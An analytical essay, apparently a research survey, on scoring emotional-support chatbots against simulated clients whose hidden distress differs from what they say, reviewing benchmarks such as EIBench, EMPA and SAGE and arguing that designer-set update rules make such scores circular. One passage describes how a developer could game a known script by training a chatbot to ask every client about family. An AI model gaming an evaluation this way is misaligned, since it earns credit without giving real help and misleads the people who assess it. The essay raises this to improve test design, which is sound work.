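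In conversations of about eight turns, 159 human clinicians drew out 56% of the hidden worries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew out 52%, and GPT-5.2 drew out 25%. With up to 20 turns, the small model Qwen-3.5-9B drew out 93%, but when it had to list the patients' specific worries afterwards, it recovered only 6% of them. It may simply be bad at writing reports, but the rule also gives credit for how a question is asked, so a model could unlock worries by being patient and attentive without understanding the answers. A test that recorded only disclosure would have ranked this small model far above the clinicians.

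### Rules estimated from counselling data

Expert rules describe how a client should respond to a good or bad reply, but some designers have tried to learn from counselling records how clients actually respond. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, used GPT-4 to label sessions with 86 clients from the AnnoMI dataset. The labels cover the client's readiness to change, the action in each utterance (such as denying, blaming, hesitating or planning), and how receptive the client is to the counsellor, on a scale from 1 to 5.

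The simulator stores a state of readiness $s$ and a receptivity $\rho$, and draws the client's next action $a$ from an average of two distributions:

$$P(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P_{\text{model}}(a \mid D) + P_{\text{data}}(a \mid s, \rho)\bigr].$$

The probability that the simulated client takes a given action is the average of a language model's estimate from the dialogue and the frequency of that action among similar clients in the data. If the model gave denial a 10% chance and similar clients denied 40% of the time, the simulated client would deny 25% of the time. Averaging is a sensible correction for models that agree too readily.

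The simulator uses data to determine how clients behave in a given state, but written checks to determine when the state changes. A client in denial starts to consider change as soon as the counsellor mentions the client's own reason for it, and moves on to planning once the counsellor has dealt with the beliefs that hinder change. Some of the frequencies are also based on few people. About 30% of the clients, or 26 people, had the highest or lowest receptivity, and the simulator divides them further by state. GPT-4 rated receptivity after seeing the client's labelled actions, and the simulator then uses receptivity to choose actions. PatientAct's trust scale is circular in the same way.

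The size of the changes in DynPatient's readiness also comes from data. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derived it from annotated counselling sessions, then set each profile's thresholds by replaying sessions. Their paper, *Know You Before You Speak*, is mainly about a chatbot that estimates its user's hidden state. Of the rules described here, DynPatient's are probably the most closely based on observed conversations.

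Replaying a session can check the timing of changes only with the original counsellor. Transcripts can't show how the same client would have responded to a different supporter, which a test has to predict. If every counsellor in the data approached shame gently, the data can't show how clients respond when a chatbot raises it bluntly. Both simulators also model readiness to change, but neither estimates the chance that a client who is hiding distress will stop hiding it, or that one who has improved will relapse.

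### Scripts that run over time

The simplest rule changes the simulated user's distress on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the supporter says. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond when distress is tied up with a delusion, such as a belief that self-harm has a spiritual purpose. Each simulated user passes through four phases in 16 turns: no distress, mild distress, moderate distress, and moderate distress with a risk of harm. One schedule gives each phase four turns. The others keep the last phase at four turns, lengthen either the mild or the moderate phase to eight, and shorten the other two. The user model receives new instructions on how to write in each phase, and the chatbot sees only the messages.

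In the test loop's notation, $h_t$ depends on $t$ and not on the reply $r_t$. Aquilina and colleagues could therefore run each user with and without the delusion on the same schedule. A rise in distress caused by a chatbot's clumsy reply would have made the comparison less clear. They found that chatbots stepped in to protect the user up to 4.5 times less often when the delusion was present, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were hardly affected.

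The same schedule couldn't be used to compare supporters A and B, since the user ends up at risk of harm however good the chatbot is. It doesn't allow for masking either. Two raters with clinical training checked that the distress in the messages matched the script, with an agreement score of 0.81 out of 1. If a user masks well, the messages shouldn't match the scripted distress, so a designer would have to check the hidden state and the words separately.

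*AnnaAgent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the simulation across several sessions. It stores the client's emotion, view of the problem, recent events, physical and mental state, and memories of earlier sessions. Within a session, a model trained on counselling dialogues predicts the client's next emotion, which the program sometimes randomly replaces with another, usually similar, emotion. Another model writes a series of stages in how the client understands the problem, and after each exchange the program judges whether to move to the next stage. The counsellor does not directly see the stored information, the predicted emotions or the stages.

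When these within-session changes were removed, the simulated client's sentences became less like those of real clients. The similarity score fell from 0.67 to 0.61 on a Chinese dataset and from 0.49 to 0.44 on an English one. But the score compares each sentence with its closest match among real clients' sentences, so a simulated client could score well with plausible sentences in the wrong order.

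Before each new session, AnnaAgent completes questionnaires about its mood and functioning, and the program randomly picks a recent event that suits the client's age, gender, job and relationship status. The client can therefore come back feeling worse, but the procedure doesn't link this to what the counsellor left undone. For example, after a session with supporter A, the man might return upset about a quarrel with a neighbour while his family still knew nothing. Wang and colleagues themselves call the way AnnaAgent coordinates memories across sessions rudimentary.

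### A constructed script for masking and relapse

None of these simulators combines masking with a relapse that depends on what the supporter did. The script below combines both for the man who has lost his job. It is a constructed example, with all numbers invented. The script stores his hidden distress $h$ from 0 to 10, whether his mask is on ($m = 1$) or off ($m = 0$), whether he has disclosed his secret, and whether anyone has addressed the cause of the problem.

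1. He starts with $h = 7$ and the mask off. In the first two turns he says that he isn't sleeping and that his wife keeps asking about work.
2. At turn 3 the mask goes on, whatever the supporter has written. The client model gets an instruction to sound relieved and grateful, and gets neither the secret nor the value of $h$.
3. If the supporter then asks about his family, the mask comes off and the program releases the secret, which is that nobody at home knows. If the supporter never asks, he never tells.
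4. If he and the supporter go on to work out how he will tell his wife, the program marks the cause as touched and lowers $h$ to 5.
5. A second session takes place a week later, with the mask off. If the cause is untouched, $h$ is still 7 and he says that things are as bad as ever. Otherwise he has told his wife, and $h$ is 3.

The distress his words should express is

$$x_t = h_t - 4m_t.$$

Suppose supporter A reassures him throughout, while B asks about his family at turn 4 and helps him plan the conversation.

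| Moment | A: hidden | A: expressed | B: hidden | B: expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Turn 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| End of first session | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of second session | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Judged only by what the client says, A has done better by the end of the first session, and only the hidden state shows otherwise. By the second session, anyone can see the difference. A follow-up conversation can therefore show even a scorer with no access to the hidden state that a chatbot soothed the client without resolving the distress, as long as the client is willing to admit the relapse.

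While the mask is on, the client model has no information about the secret, so its thanks contain no trace of shame. The remark about his wife in the second turn gives the supporter a particular reason to ask about his family. Without such a hint, success on the test would depend mostly on luck.

A script like this makes comparisons between chatbots fair and repeatable. The client starts hiding its distress at turn 3 in every run, so if clients relapse in all 50 runs with chatbot A but in only 5 of 50 with chatbot B, the difference comes from the chatbots, not from inconsistent client behavior. When a result looks wrong, evaluators can check the stored record to see which condition failed.

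But a scripted relapse tests only whether the supporter met the script's condition. A search for the word "family" would accept "how's the family?" as small talk and miss "who else knows about this?". A language model could recognise both as questions, but its classification would then become part of the rule. A supporter might also help in a way the script doesn't count, such as encouraging him to confide first in a friend who had been through the same thing, and he would still relapse. The designer chose the four-point gap between A and B in the second session, so it doesn't measure how much better B is. The week's delay is equally arbitrary. The hospital patients whom nurses calmed with reassurance often became agitated again immediately.

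A developer who knew the script could also game the test by training a chatbot to ask every client about family, which would irritate many people. Varying the hidden cause from client to client would help. Adding sincere clients, who give the same thanks at turn 3 but whose hidden distress has fallen, would also help if the test deducted marks from supporters that kept probing them. The program could also pick the turn at which masking starts at random and save that choice, so that every supporter faced the same sequence without its developer knowing it in advance.

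## Comparing the hidden state with what the client says

The script for masking and relapse gives an evaluator two records of each conversation, one of the man's hidden distress and one of the distress he expresses. The formulas below, which are illustrative and don't come from a published benchmark, turn those records into scores. After $T$ replies from the supporter,

$$I_x = x_0 - x_T, \qquad I_h = h_0 - h_T, \qquad g_T = h_T - x_T.$$

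Expressed improvement, $I_x$, is the fall in expressed distress, and hidden improvement, $I_h$, is the fall in hidden distress. Their difference, $I_x - I_h$, is positive when expressed distress has fallen more than hidden distress. The final gap, $g_T$, is positive when the client is still masking distress at the end.

The difference also equals the growth of the gap during the conversation:

$$I_x - I_h = g_T - g_0.$$

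A client may already be masking in the opening message, before the supporter has written anything. The final gap includes that early masking, while the difference leaves it out.

Suppose the man who has lost his job gets four replies from each supporter, and both scales run from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Record | Start | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
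| Supporter A, hidden | 8 | 7.75 | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7 |
| Supporter A, expressed | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Supporter B, hidden | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Supporter B, expressed | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The scores are then:

| Score | Supporter A | Supporter B |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed improvement | 6 | 3 |
| Hidden improvement | 1 | 4 |
| Difference | 5 | −1 |
| Final gap | 6 | 0 |

The man's words show 6 points of improvement with supporter A and 3 with B, but his hidden state improves by 1 point with A and 4 with B. Five of the six points of visible improvement with A therefore don't reflect a change in how he feels. With B, he becomes franker as well as less distressed. After B's first reply he feels a little better but sounds the same, so anyone judging only by his words at that point would conclude that B had done nothing.

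The gap between hidden and stated improvement is a poor grade on its own, because a supporter that changed neither would get a perfect score of zero. Hidden improvement has to be the main result, with the gap showing how badly a reader of the transcript would have misjudged it. Both results also depend on the simulation's update rule, and a different rule could reverse the ranking of supporters.

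### Benchmarks that score one record

Published benchmarks mostly use either a record of the client's hidden state or a record of what the client says. EIBench and EMPA score the hidden state, and a 2025 framework for emotional trajectories scores the visible words. None of the three calculates the difference between the two.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot can improve a simulated user's mood and trust within eight replies. In one sample scenario, very similar to the man's, a woman laid off after eight years hasn't told her family and can't face going home. The simulator keeps two private numbers, anger and trust, each from 0 to 100. In support scenarios, "anger" stands for sadness or despair, and "trust" for feeling heard, comforted and safe.

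After each chatbot reply, the model playing the client writes a short reflection on the client's most pressing need and whether the reply met it. It then changes each number, normally by at most 8 points. A generic acknowledgement is worth 1 or 2 points, a reply that deals concretely with the client's concern is worth 3 to 5, and one that really changes the client's stance is worth 6 to 8.

Each scenario has a starting value, a realistic good ending and a clear failure on both scales. For a number $v$ that moves towards the good ending, the score is

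$$f = \frac{v_T - v_{\text{start}}}{v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{start}}},$$

with a maximum of 1. Movement towards failure gives a negative score, down to −1. The final score is the average for anger and trust.

The average can hide some of the difference between A and B. In an invented example, the man's anger starts at 80 and would be 40 in a good ending, while his trust starts at 45 and would be 75. After eight replies, A has lowered his anger only to 70, a quarter of the way to the good ending, which scores 0.25. Its warmth has raised his trust to 75, which scores 1. B has lowered his anger to 40 and raised his trust to 60, which score 1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.625 for A and 0.75 for B, although B reduced his anger four times as much.

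EIBench also allows little masking. The client's tone has to follow the stored numbers, so a client with anger above 60 should write sharp, clipped replies. The starting values and endings also describe what a client would visibly say or do. A client with anger at 70 who wrote "thanks, I feel better" would be breaking the instructions. If the simulator works as intended, $h$ and $x$ stay close together. Scoring $h$ is then a convenient alternative to reading $x$, but it can't catch many clients whose words mislead, because there should be few of them.

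*EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SAGE's, tracks the client's unmet needs instead of mood. Before the conversation, a judge model reads the client's persona card and sets three deficits: being understood, having one's feelings recognised, and feeling able to act. During the conversation, the judge regularly marks progress and setbacks on each. Progress adds 1 or 3 points, and a setback subtracts between 2 and 5.

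With $\mathbf{d}$ for the three deficits and $\mathbf{v}$ for the net points a reply earns, the reply's effect is

$$\Delta E = \frac{\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert}.$$

A point therefore counts for more when it goes to a need with a larger deficit. Suppose the man's deficits are 6, 10 and 15, which gives $\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert = 19$. In its first reassurance, A recognises a feeling he has expressed and earns 1 point on the second need, so the effect is $10/19 \approx 0.53$. B earns 1 point on the first need for clarifying what he is afraid of, and 3 points on the third for freeing him from the fear that stops him telling his wife. The effect is $51/19 \approx 2.68$. If A keeps repeating its reassurance, the judge can take off 5 points on the second need for formulaic comfort, and the effect becomes $-50/19 \approx -2.63$.

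EMPA could therefore rank B above A even if the man thanked both in the same words. But the deficits mostly measure how well the replies suited the persona card. They fall when the judge approves of a reply, whether or not the simulated client has responded to it.

Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 ordinary replies with showy but empty ones made of platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. EMPA's score fell by 4.36 on average, while the score from a model judge without the scoring guide rose by 1.65. This is good evidence that an unguided judge can mistake emotional language for help. But EMPA's guide explicitly includes penalties for such language, so the test partly measures whether the judge followed the guide. The geometry may not have been needed to detect the empty replies, since a version that kept the guide but added up the points marked down 85.9% of them, compared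 with 81.6% for the full method.

Seed 2.0 is a milder version of supporter A. It matched Gemini 3 Pro on outcomes but scored far lower on efficiency, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to low-risk soothing without real progress. By their own measure, though, Seed 2.0 closed about four-fifths of the clients' deficits on average, so it seems to have helped them slowly rather than only soothed them.

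The framework that scores visible words is in Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*. They had GPT-4o play users in 118 situations, each for about 40 turns. A sentiment model gave each of the user's turns a score $s_t$ from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and they summarised the scores in three ways. Baseline Emotional Level is the average:

$$\text{BEL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

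Emotional Trajectory Volatility gives more weight to changes that start from a low mood. In the form they use for calculation, it is

$$\text{ETV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (1 - s_{t-1})(s_t - s_{t-1}).$$

Emotional Centroid Position compares the average mood before each exchange, $C_x$, with the average after it, $C_y$. Most terms cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$C_y - C_x = \frac{s_T - s_0}{T},$$

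or simply expressed improvement per turn.

The worked example fits these formulas if $s = 1 - x/10$. Supporter A then beats B on all three, by 0.725 to 0.45 on the average, about 0.073 to 0.045 on volatility, and 0.15 to 0.075 on improvement per turn. Tracking the whole trajectory therefore doesn't help when the client masks throughout.

The framework's disturbance events might help. Tan and colleagues wrote 1,152 of them. Each is a piece of bad news that the program gives the simulated user partway through the conversation, and the chatbot has to infer it from what the user says. In one example, an overworked project manager receives a harsh email from a colleague at turn 21. If the event at turn 21 were instead the man's wife ringing his old office, he would probably panic after talking to A, but not if B had already helped him tell her. The visible record would then show a previously hidden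 difference. This works only if the event relates to the problem that the supporter left unsolved. An unrelated email would usefully test how well the chatbot handles new distress, but it would reveal little about the old distress.

The closest published comparison of the hidden state with what the client says describes the client rather than grading the supporter. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on SAGE's hidden score alone. They also built a more reserved version of SAGE's client and measured how fully each version's replies expressed its inner thoughts and needs. The ordinary client scored 78.6% and the reserved one 63.6%, so even the reserved client expressed most of its thoughts and needs.

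### Errors of scale, reading and judgment

Subtracting $x$ from $h$ makes sense only if a point means the same on both scales, and usually it doesn't. SAGE's hidden number measures engagement and enjoyment, for example, while a sentiment classifier's score of 0.9 may be only its confidence that a text is positive. If a reader of typed messages never rates distress above 7, because text lacks tears and a shaking voice, a completely frank client with a hidden distress of 10 would still have a gap of 3.

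One remedy is to calibrate the reader on simulated clients who are instructed to say exactly how they feel. The evaluator runs these clients at each level of $h$, records the reader's scores, and uses them to convert $x$ to the scale of $h$. A simpler remedy is to compare only the supporters' rankings on $x$ and $h$. Both of the man's conversations start from the same values, but he ends with lower expressed distress after A and lower hidden distress after B. This reversal holds under any change of units that keeps the order of the scores, although the size of the 6-point gap depends on the units.

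Classifiers can mistake a client's politeness for lower distress. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated users with people in settings such as customer service, and reports that 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns were polite, against 15.3% of people's. If GPT-4o is equally polite when it plays someone in distress, part of any fall in $x$ will come from politeness. This would raise every supporter's score, but probably not equally, because clients are more likely to give thanks for warm reassurance than for a difficult question.

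Tan and colleagues' sentiment model agreed with human labels about 75% of the time in Chinese and 90% in English. They had removed neutral dialogues and kept only those on which all the annotators agreed, which makes the task easier. More fundamentally, the annotators labelled the sentiment they could see, so a classifier that matched them perfectly would still classify the man's "thanks, I feel better" as positive.

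The correction for bias may add to the problem. When the model scores a turn, it gets several guesses at the user's previous mood, drawn from a distribution whose average starts negative and drifts towards neutral over the conversation. This assumes that emotional support generally works, which is what the test is supposed to measure. For a man who is still at 7 after forty turns, the guesses will tend to be too positive. The benefit is also small, since the correction raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

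People can miss things in a transcript too. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a supportive reply can do: soothe, offer a new perspective, or endorse the user's own account of who or what is to blame. Lay raters noticed only 60% of the endorsements that experts had confirmed. If supporter A agreed with the man that his family would lose respect for him, A would strengthen the belief that keeps him silent, but the man might feel understood and many readers might see nothing wrong.

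Giving a judge the hidden state solves some of these problems, but the judge may then grade the supporter on knowing things the client hasn't revealed. LifeSide gives its judge the client's hidden thoughts, and EMPA gives its judge the persona card. For the client's need to have feelings recognised, EMPA awards 1 point for accurately acknowledging an emotion the client has expressed and 3 for responding to a deeper one the client hasn't mentioned. If the man has written only that he is tired, a chatbot that tells him "you're ashamed because of your father" would be right, but it would have no good reason to say so. A chatbot that guessed like this with real people would often be confidently wrong.

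There is some evidence that giving judges access to the hidden state helps more than it hurts. When Ye and colleagues gave four judges a profile and inferred states, three predicted empathy ratings better. DeepSeek-R1's correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.43, while GPT-4's fell from 0.35 to 0.33. But inferred states are less likely than a simulator's stored secrets to include information the chatbot couldn't have known.

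In a fairer scoring method, a judge who can't see the hidden state would first list the concerns a careful listener could reasonably suspect. The supporter would lose marks only for ignoring those concerns. It could earn full marks by asking a tentative question, such as whether anything at home is making this harder, and would not have to guess the answer.

The hidden numbers also contain errors. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that EIBench's step-by-step updates are noisy. If each update were off by about 2 points at random, the total after eight steps would typically be off by about 6. If the model playing the client always erred by 2 points in the chatbot's favor, the total would be off by 16, and running more conversations wouldn't average that out.

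EIBench's results show a consistent bias toward the model that plays the clients. Qwen3-Max came third of 15 chatbots when it played the clients and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second when it played the clients and tenth when Qwen3-Max did. When Zhu and colleagues left out each simulator's score for its own model, the two rankings correlated at 0.93. They also had 42 people play the clients, talk to two chatbots at a time and pick the better one. Their ranking correlated at 0.82 and 0.70 with the simulators' rankings. This supports the order of the chatbots fairly well, but not the size of any change in anger or trust, which the people never rated.

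The human evidence for EMPA is weaker. In a small pilot, annotators studied a persona card and tried to judge replies as that person would, but they disagreed substantially. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adopting an unfamiliar character, such as an elite climber, so they don't treat the ratings as ground truth. That is reasonable, but without reliable human ratings, there is little reason to trust one model's fine distinctions about the same characters.

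### Testing for leaks

A hidden state is useful only if the client's replies don't give it away, through either facts or phrasing. If the man's thanks always come with "I suppose" or a sigh, supporters can learn the signal, and the test becomes much easier than a conversation with someone who masks well. Xiao and colleagues warn that an unusually articulate simulated client can make a difficult concern easier to identify than it would be in practice, and they check both what their clients disclose and how they express it against the original dialogues.

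An evaluator can check for leaks by asking a reader to predict $h$ from the client's visible words alone. The reader can be a person or a model, and gets neither the profile nor the supporter's replies. The replies have to go because a reader who saw A reassure the man four times might guess that he was still distressed, even if his own words gave nothing away. With $\hat{h}$ for the reader's predictions and $\bar{h}$ for the average hidden distress over all the conversations, a simple leak score is

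$$L = 1 - \frac{\sum (h - \hat{h})^2}{\sum (h - \bar{h})^2}.$$

A score of 1 means the reader recovers the hidden distress exactly. A score of 0 means the reader does no better than by guessing the average every time, and a negative score means the client's words mislead the reader.

The evaluator should calculate the score separately for turns with masking and turns without it. The score should be near zero or below on masked turns and high on the others, because the supporter can't learn the client's state if the client's words never reflect it. A single score for all turns could look moderate even if the client's words clearly revealed its state on masked turns and failed to reveal it on the others.

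In a stricter test, the evaluator collects 100 messages in which clients say they feel better, half from clients whose hidden distress has fallen and half from maskers, and asks a reader to sort them into the two groups. Guessing would give about 50 correct answers, while 90 would mean that the maskers have a recognisable style. Using several readers is best, because a model from the same family as the simulator may detect habits of wording that people miss. A supporter from that family could also use those habits to identify maskers.

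Some simulators store the hidden state as text, so the reader has to describe the client's feelings in words, and a lenient judge might accept "a bit worried" as a match for terror. *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026) uses a stricter rule when comparing descriptions of what a speaker felt, letting the judge count a feeling only if the text states it explicitly. A leak test could likewise count a secret as leaked only when the reader names it.

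A simulator can pass the test without being realistic. For example, a client that replied "fine" to everything would pass because it would reveal nothing. A good simulator has to remove accidental clues but keep deliberate ones, such as the man's early remark about his wife.

### Gaps that clients choose

A client may also choose to leave a gap between what he feels and what he says. Many therapy clients keep secrets from therapists they have seen for months, and people may have even better reasons not to confide in a chatbot. The man may want his wife to be the first person he tells. He may not trust the company that stores the conversation, or he may have opened the app for ten minutes of distraction and got what he wanted.

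Suppose the client's hidden distress falls from 8 to 4, but the distress he expresses stays at 1 because he never complains to strangers. Expressed improvement is zero and the final gap is 3, yet the supporter has helped him as much as B did in the worked example. Now suppose a chatbot presses him until he admits everything, so his expressed distress rises from 3 to 7 while his hidden distress stays at 7. The gap closes completely even though he is no better off.

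Training a chatbot to minimise the gap between the hidden state and what the client says would reward prying. It would be better to store the client's willingness to talk separately from the distress, and to treat a refusal as information about what this client wants. If a client says he would rather not discuss his family, a chatbot that accepts this and tells him he can come back to it should not be marked down for the remaining gap.

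## Why a hidden state may only repeat its designer's theory

Storing willingness to talk separately from distress gives a simulated client two hidden numbers instead of one, but a designer still has to decide what makes each number rise or fall. That decision causes a problem for every score based on a hidden state:

1. The designer decides which replies lower the client's hidden distress.
2. The test scores each supporter by how far hidden distress falls.
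3. Once the supporters have written their replies, the ranking follows from the designer's decision.
4. The ranking therefore can't be evidence that the designer was right about people.

### The same conversations under two rules

In the two conversations with the man who has lost his job, his hidden distress starts at 8. Supporter A reassures him in all four replies, while supporter B addresses the cause of his distress in all four. Rule 1 gives the hidden values in the earlier worked example, and Rule 2 swaps Rule 1's two numbers.

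| | Fall in $h$ per reassuring reply | Fall in $h$ per reply on the cause | A ends at | B ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Rule 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 7 |

Nobody has changed a word of either conversation, yet A now wins. The amount of masking has changed too. The final gap, which was 6 points with A and zero with B, is now 3 points with each. (In a live run, the new values of $h$ might also change what he writes and how the supporters answer. Rescoring saved conversations avoids this complication.)

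The general case shows which part of the result the designer supplies. Let a reassuring reply lower $h$ by $a$ and a reply on the cause lower it by $b$. If each supporter writes $T$ replies, of which $c$ deal with the cause and the rest reassure, then hidden improvement is $I_h = aT + (b-a)c$. The difference between the two supporters is

$$I_{h,B} - I_{h,A} = (b-a)(c_B - c_A).$$

The first bracket is the designer's assumption about people, and the second is a fact about the chatbots that the test measures. The test can therefore show that B deals with causes more often than A, which is useful to know, although a simple count of replies would show it too. Concluding that B helps people more requires knowing that $b$ is greater than $a$ for real people, which more simulated conversations cannot establish.

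Published rules have more parts, but each part involves a similar choice. Xiao and colleagues' simulator detects openings for clarification, questioning and emotional reflection, and changes the client's state partly according to whether the therapist used them. If supporter B drafted a message for the man to send his wife, it would fit none of these categories, so it might count for little however much it helped him.

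A complicated rule can still produce results its designer didn't expect. PatientAct's trust rule, for example, might give B no more credit than A, because B could start planning before the man is ready. Such results are useful for working out what the designer's theory implies, but they don't show that the theory is true.

### Letting a language model decide

A designer who doesn't want to choose $a$ and $b$ can ask a language model how the client would feel after each reply. The assumption about how clients react then comes from the model's instructions and training. The instructions may contain most of it, as when Zhang and colleagues have a model write SAGE's reaction rules before the conversation starts. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a simpler case in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The paper calls the simulated customer's willingness "a fixed input,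 not a behavior". The instructions tell the customer to end the conversation only when its goal has been met, so it can never decide against the goal.

A language model's training can add assumptions to a simulated client that nobody wrote down. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines simulated users that still behave partly like helpful assistants, and so credit a chatbot with success when a real user would have left. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the role of a user made the messages shorter and more informal, but it could also exaggerate the simulated users' behaviour and blur the differences between them.

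The choice of model to play the client can change a result much as the choice of rule does. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. In SAGE, the credit chatbots received for offering only reassurance also depended on which model played the client, although the chatbots' rankings stayed similar.

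A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about what comforts people, so its guess is probably better than a number a designer makes up. But much of that writing is advice, which reflects theories of what ought to help. The model's values of $a$ and $b$ are also harder to inspect than a written rule, because a designer has to estimate them by feeding the model many replies.

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated clients to be faithful to a theory. It represents each client as a network in which arrows show how thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events affect one another. For the man, one arrow might run from shame to avoiding his wife's questions, and another from avoidance back to shame. The clients come from 516 psychotherapy case reports, which GPT-5 expanded into 3,096 profiles. GPT-5 also drew the example networks used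 to train one model, the Observer, to turn a profile into a network. A second model, the Actor, plays the client based on a network. The Observer then tries to reconstruct the network from the conversation, and training favours the conversations that let it do this best.

A high reconstruction score shows that the Actor expresses the theory clearly enough for the Observer to recognise it. If real shame doesn't work as the arrows suggest, training will make the client express a mistaken theory more clearly. The reward also favours clients whose inner states are easy to infer, which is a problem for a test of masking. Li and colleagues have some evidence from outside this training loop, since 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and gave SimAI the highest average ratings for authenticity. But people who learned the same clinical theories may find a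 client authentic because it fits those theories.

### Tests of known failures

One reply to the circularity argument is that many useful tests have rules set by their designers. A simulated client might write that he isn't sleeping and that his wife keeps asking about work, and the chatbot might tell him four times that everyone feels like this. A clinician can call that poor support without knowing how quickly the client's distress would fall. The simulator only has to create the situation and record whether the chatbot followed up on the clues.

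*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a safety test in which a simulated user talks to a mental-health chatbot and a model judge applies a fixed rubric. The paper raises the questions of whether the simulated users behave realistically and whether the judge's ratings are credible. Clinicians rated a small set of early conversations and generally found the simulated users highly realistic.

I think this reply works for failures that are bad on any sensible theory, such as ignoring a mention of suicide. It doesn't justify using falls in $h$ to rank chatbots that avoid those failures. It is also weaker for soothing without resolution, because an hour of reassurance may be what some people want on the day they lose a job. A pass also proves less than a failure. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* concludes that doing well with a simulator shows only that an agent can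 handle that simulator.

### Agreement between simulators

Another reply is that designers can build simulators on different theories and see whether the simulators agree. The population biologist Richard Levins defended this approach for models in general in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) quotes this line alongside later criticism of the method.

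How much agreement is worth depends on the word "independent". Suppose two simulators each rank A and B correctly 70% of the time, an invented figure, and both put B first. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.84.$$

The chance is only about 0.75 if the second simulator copies the first one in half of cases, and it stays at 0.70 if the second always copies.

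The philosophy paper *Derivational Robustness and Independence* explains that agreement between models can be informative even when they share assumptions. If two models reach the same result from different simplifications, neither simplification is necessary for the result, but a false assumption common to both could still be responsible. For example, if one simulator uses the beliefs described by cognitive behavioural therapy, another uses unmet emotional needs, and B wins with both, then B's win doesn't depend on what is specific to either theory. But both designers may have assumed that talking about a cause brings relief within the same conversation, which would be wrong for a man who spends the next two days dreading what he has agreed to do.

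Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. In a smaller, exploratory comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same 6 of 46 difficult questions.

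*The Average Patient* had 17 models answer a depression questionnaire as patients of a stated severity, and found that they shared an error. Among responses with the same fairly high total scores, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the items, and the models to at most 4.5%. Real people tend to have some symptoms and not others, while the models reported a little of nearly everything. A designer could therefore find that all 17 models agreed and still have the wrong picture of a patient.

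Changing the theory behind the simulated client is probably a better test than changing the language model that plays it. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which compares simulated patients with depression to real ones, found that the simulator's design mattered more than the language model. Results are especially informative when two designs rank the chatbots differently, because the ranking then depends on a choice the designer has yet to justify.

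### Rules estimated from people

The most promising answer to this objection is to estimate $a$ and $b$ from human data, as Luo and colleagues partly did for changes in readiness. Researchers could measure how much each kind of reply lowers people's distress, so the designer would not have to make up the values.

Counselling transcripts can't supply these numbers on their own. Counsellors may mainly reassure clients who are getting worse, in which case distress would tend to rise after reassurance even if reassurance helped. Someone also has to label the replies and judge the client's distress, and anyone who sees only the transcript will mistake well-hidden distress for relief. Researchers would need to assign replies at random and ask people privately how they felt after each one.

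The experiment by Batenburg and Das is a small step towards this. The message about learning worked better than the comforting one only among people who had written about their emotions. For them, the result seems to support something closer to rule 1, but a rule with one fixed number per kind of reply would not fit everyone. Human data can replace some of the designer's guesses, but the designer still chooses which differences between people the rule includes.

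### What would count as evidence

Psychologists faced a similar problem when testing for anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that researchers can come to trust such a test by checking a network of predictions. A theory of anxiety might predict who will sweat under threat, whom friends will describe as tense, and which groups of patients will score highest. If many different predictions come true, researchers have reason to believe that the test measures anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation," meaning that a clever argument cannot replace data.

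Their approach also explains why circularity need not be permanent. People came to trust early thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but thermometers later revealed regularities that touch could not, such as steady melting points. A hidden state could likewise start as a guess and become credible by predicting things its designer didn't build in. For the man, these might include how he sleeps that week, whether he tells his wife, and how he answers a private questionnaire.

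Most current evidence doesn't test such predictions. SAGE's correlation of 0.82 is between scores and thoughts that the same model wrote. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), 15 simulated patients completed established psychological questionnaires. Their answers can show that a patient described as depressed answers like a depressed person, but not that the patient changes realistically after a supportive reply. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency can lower a test's validity if the theory behind the test doesn't call for it.

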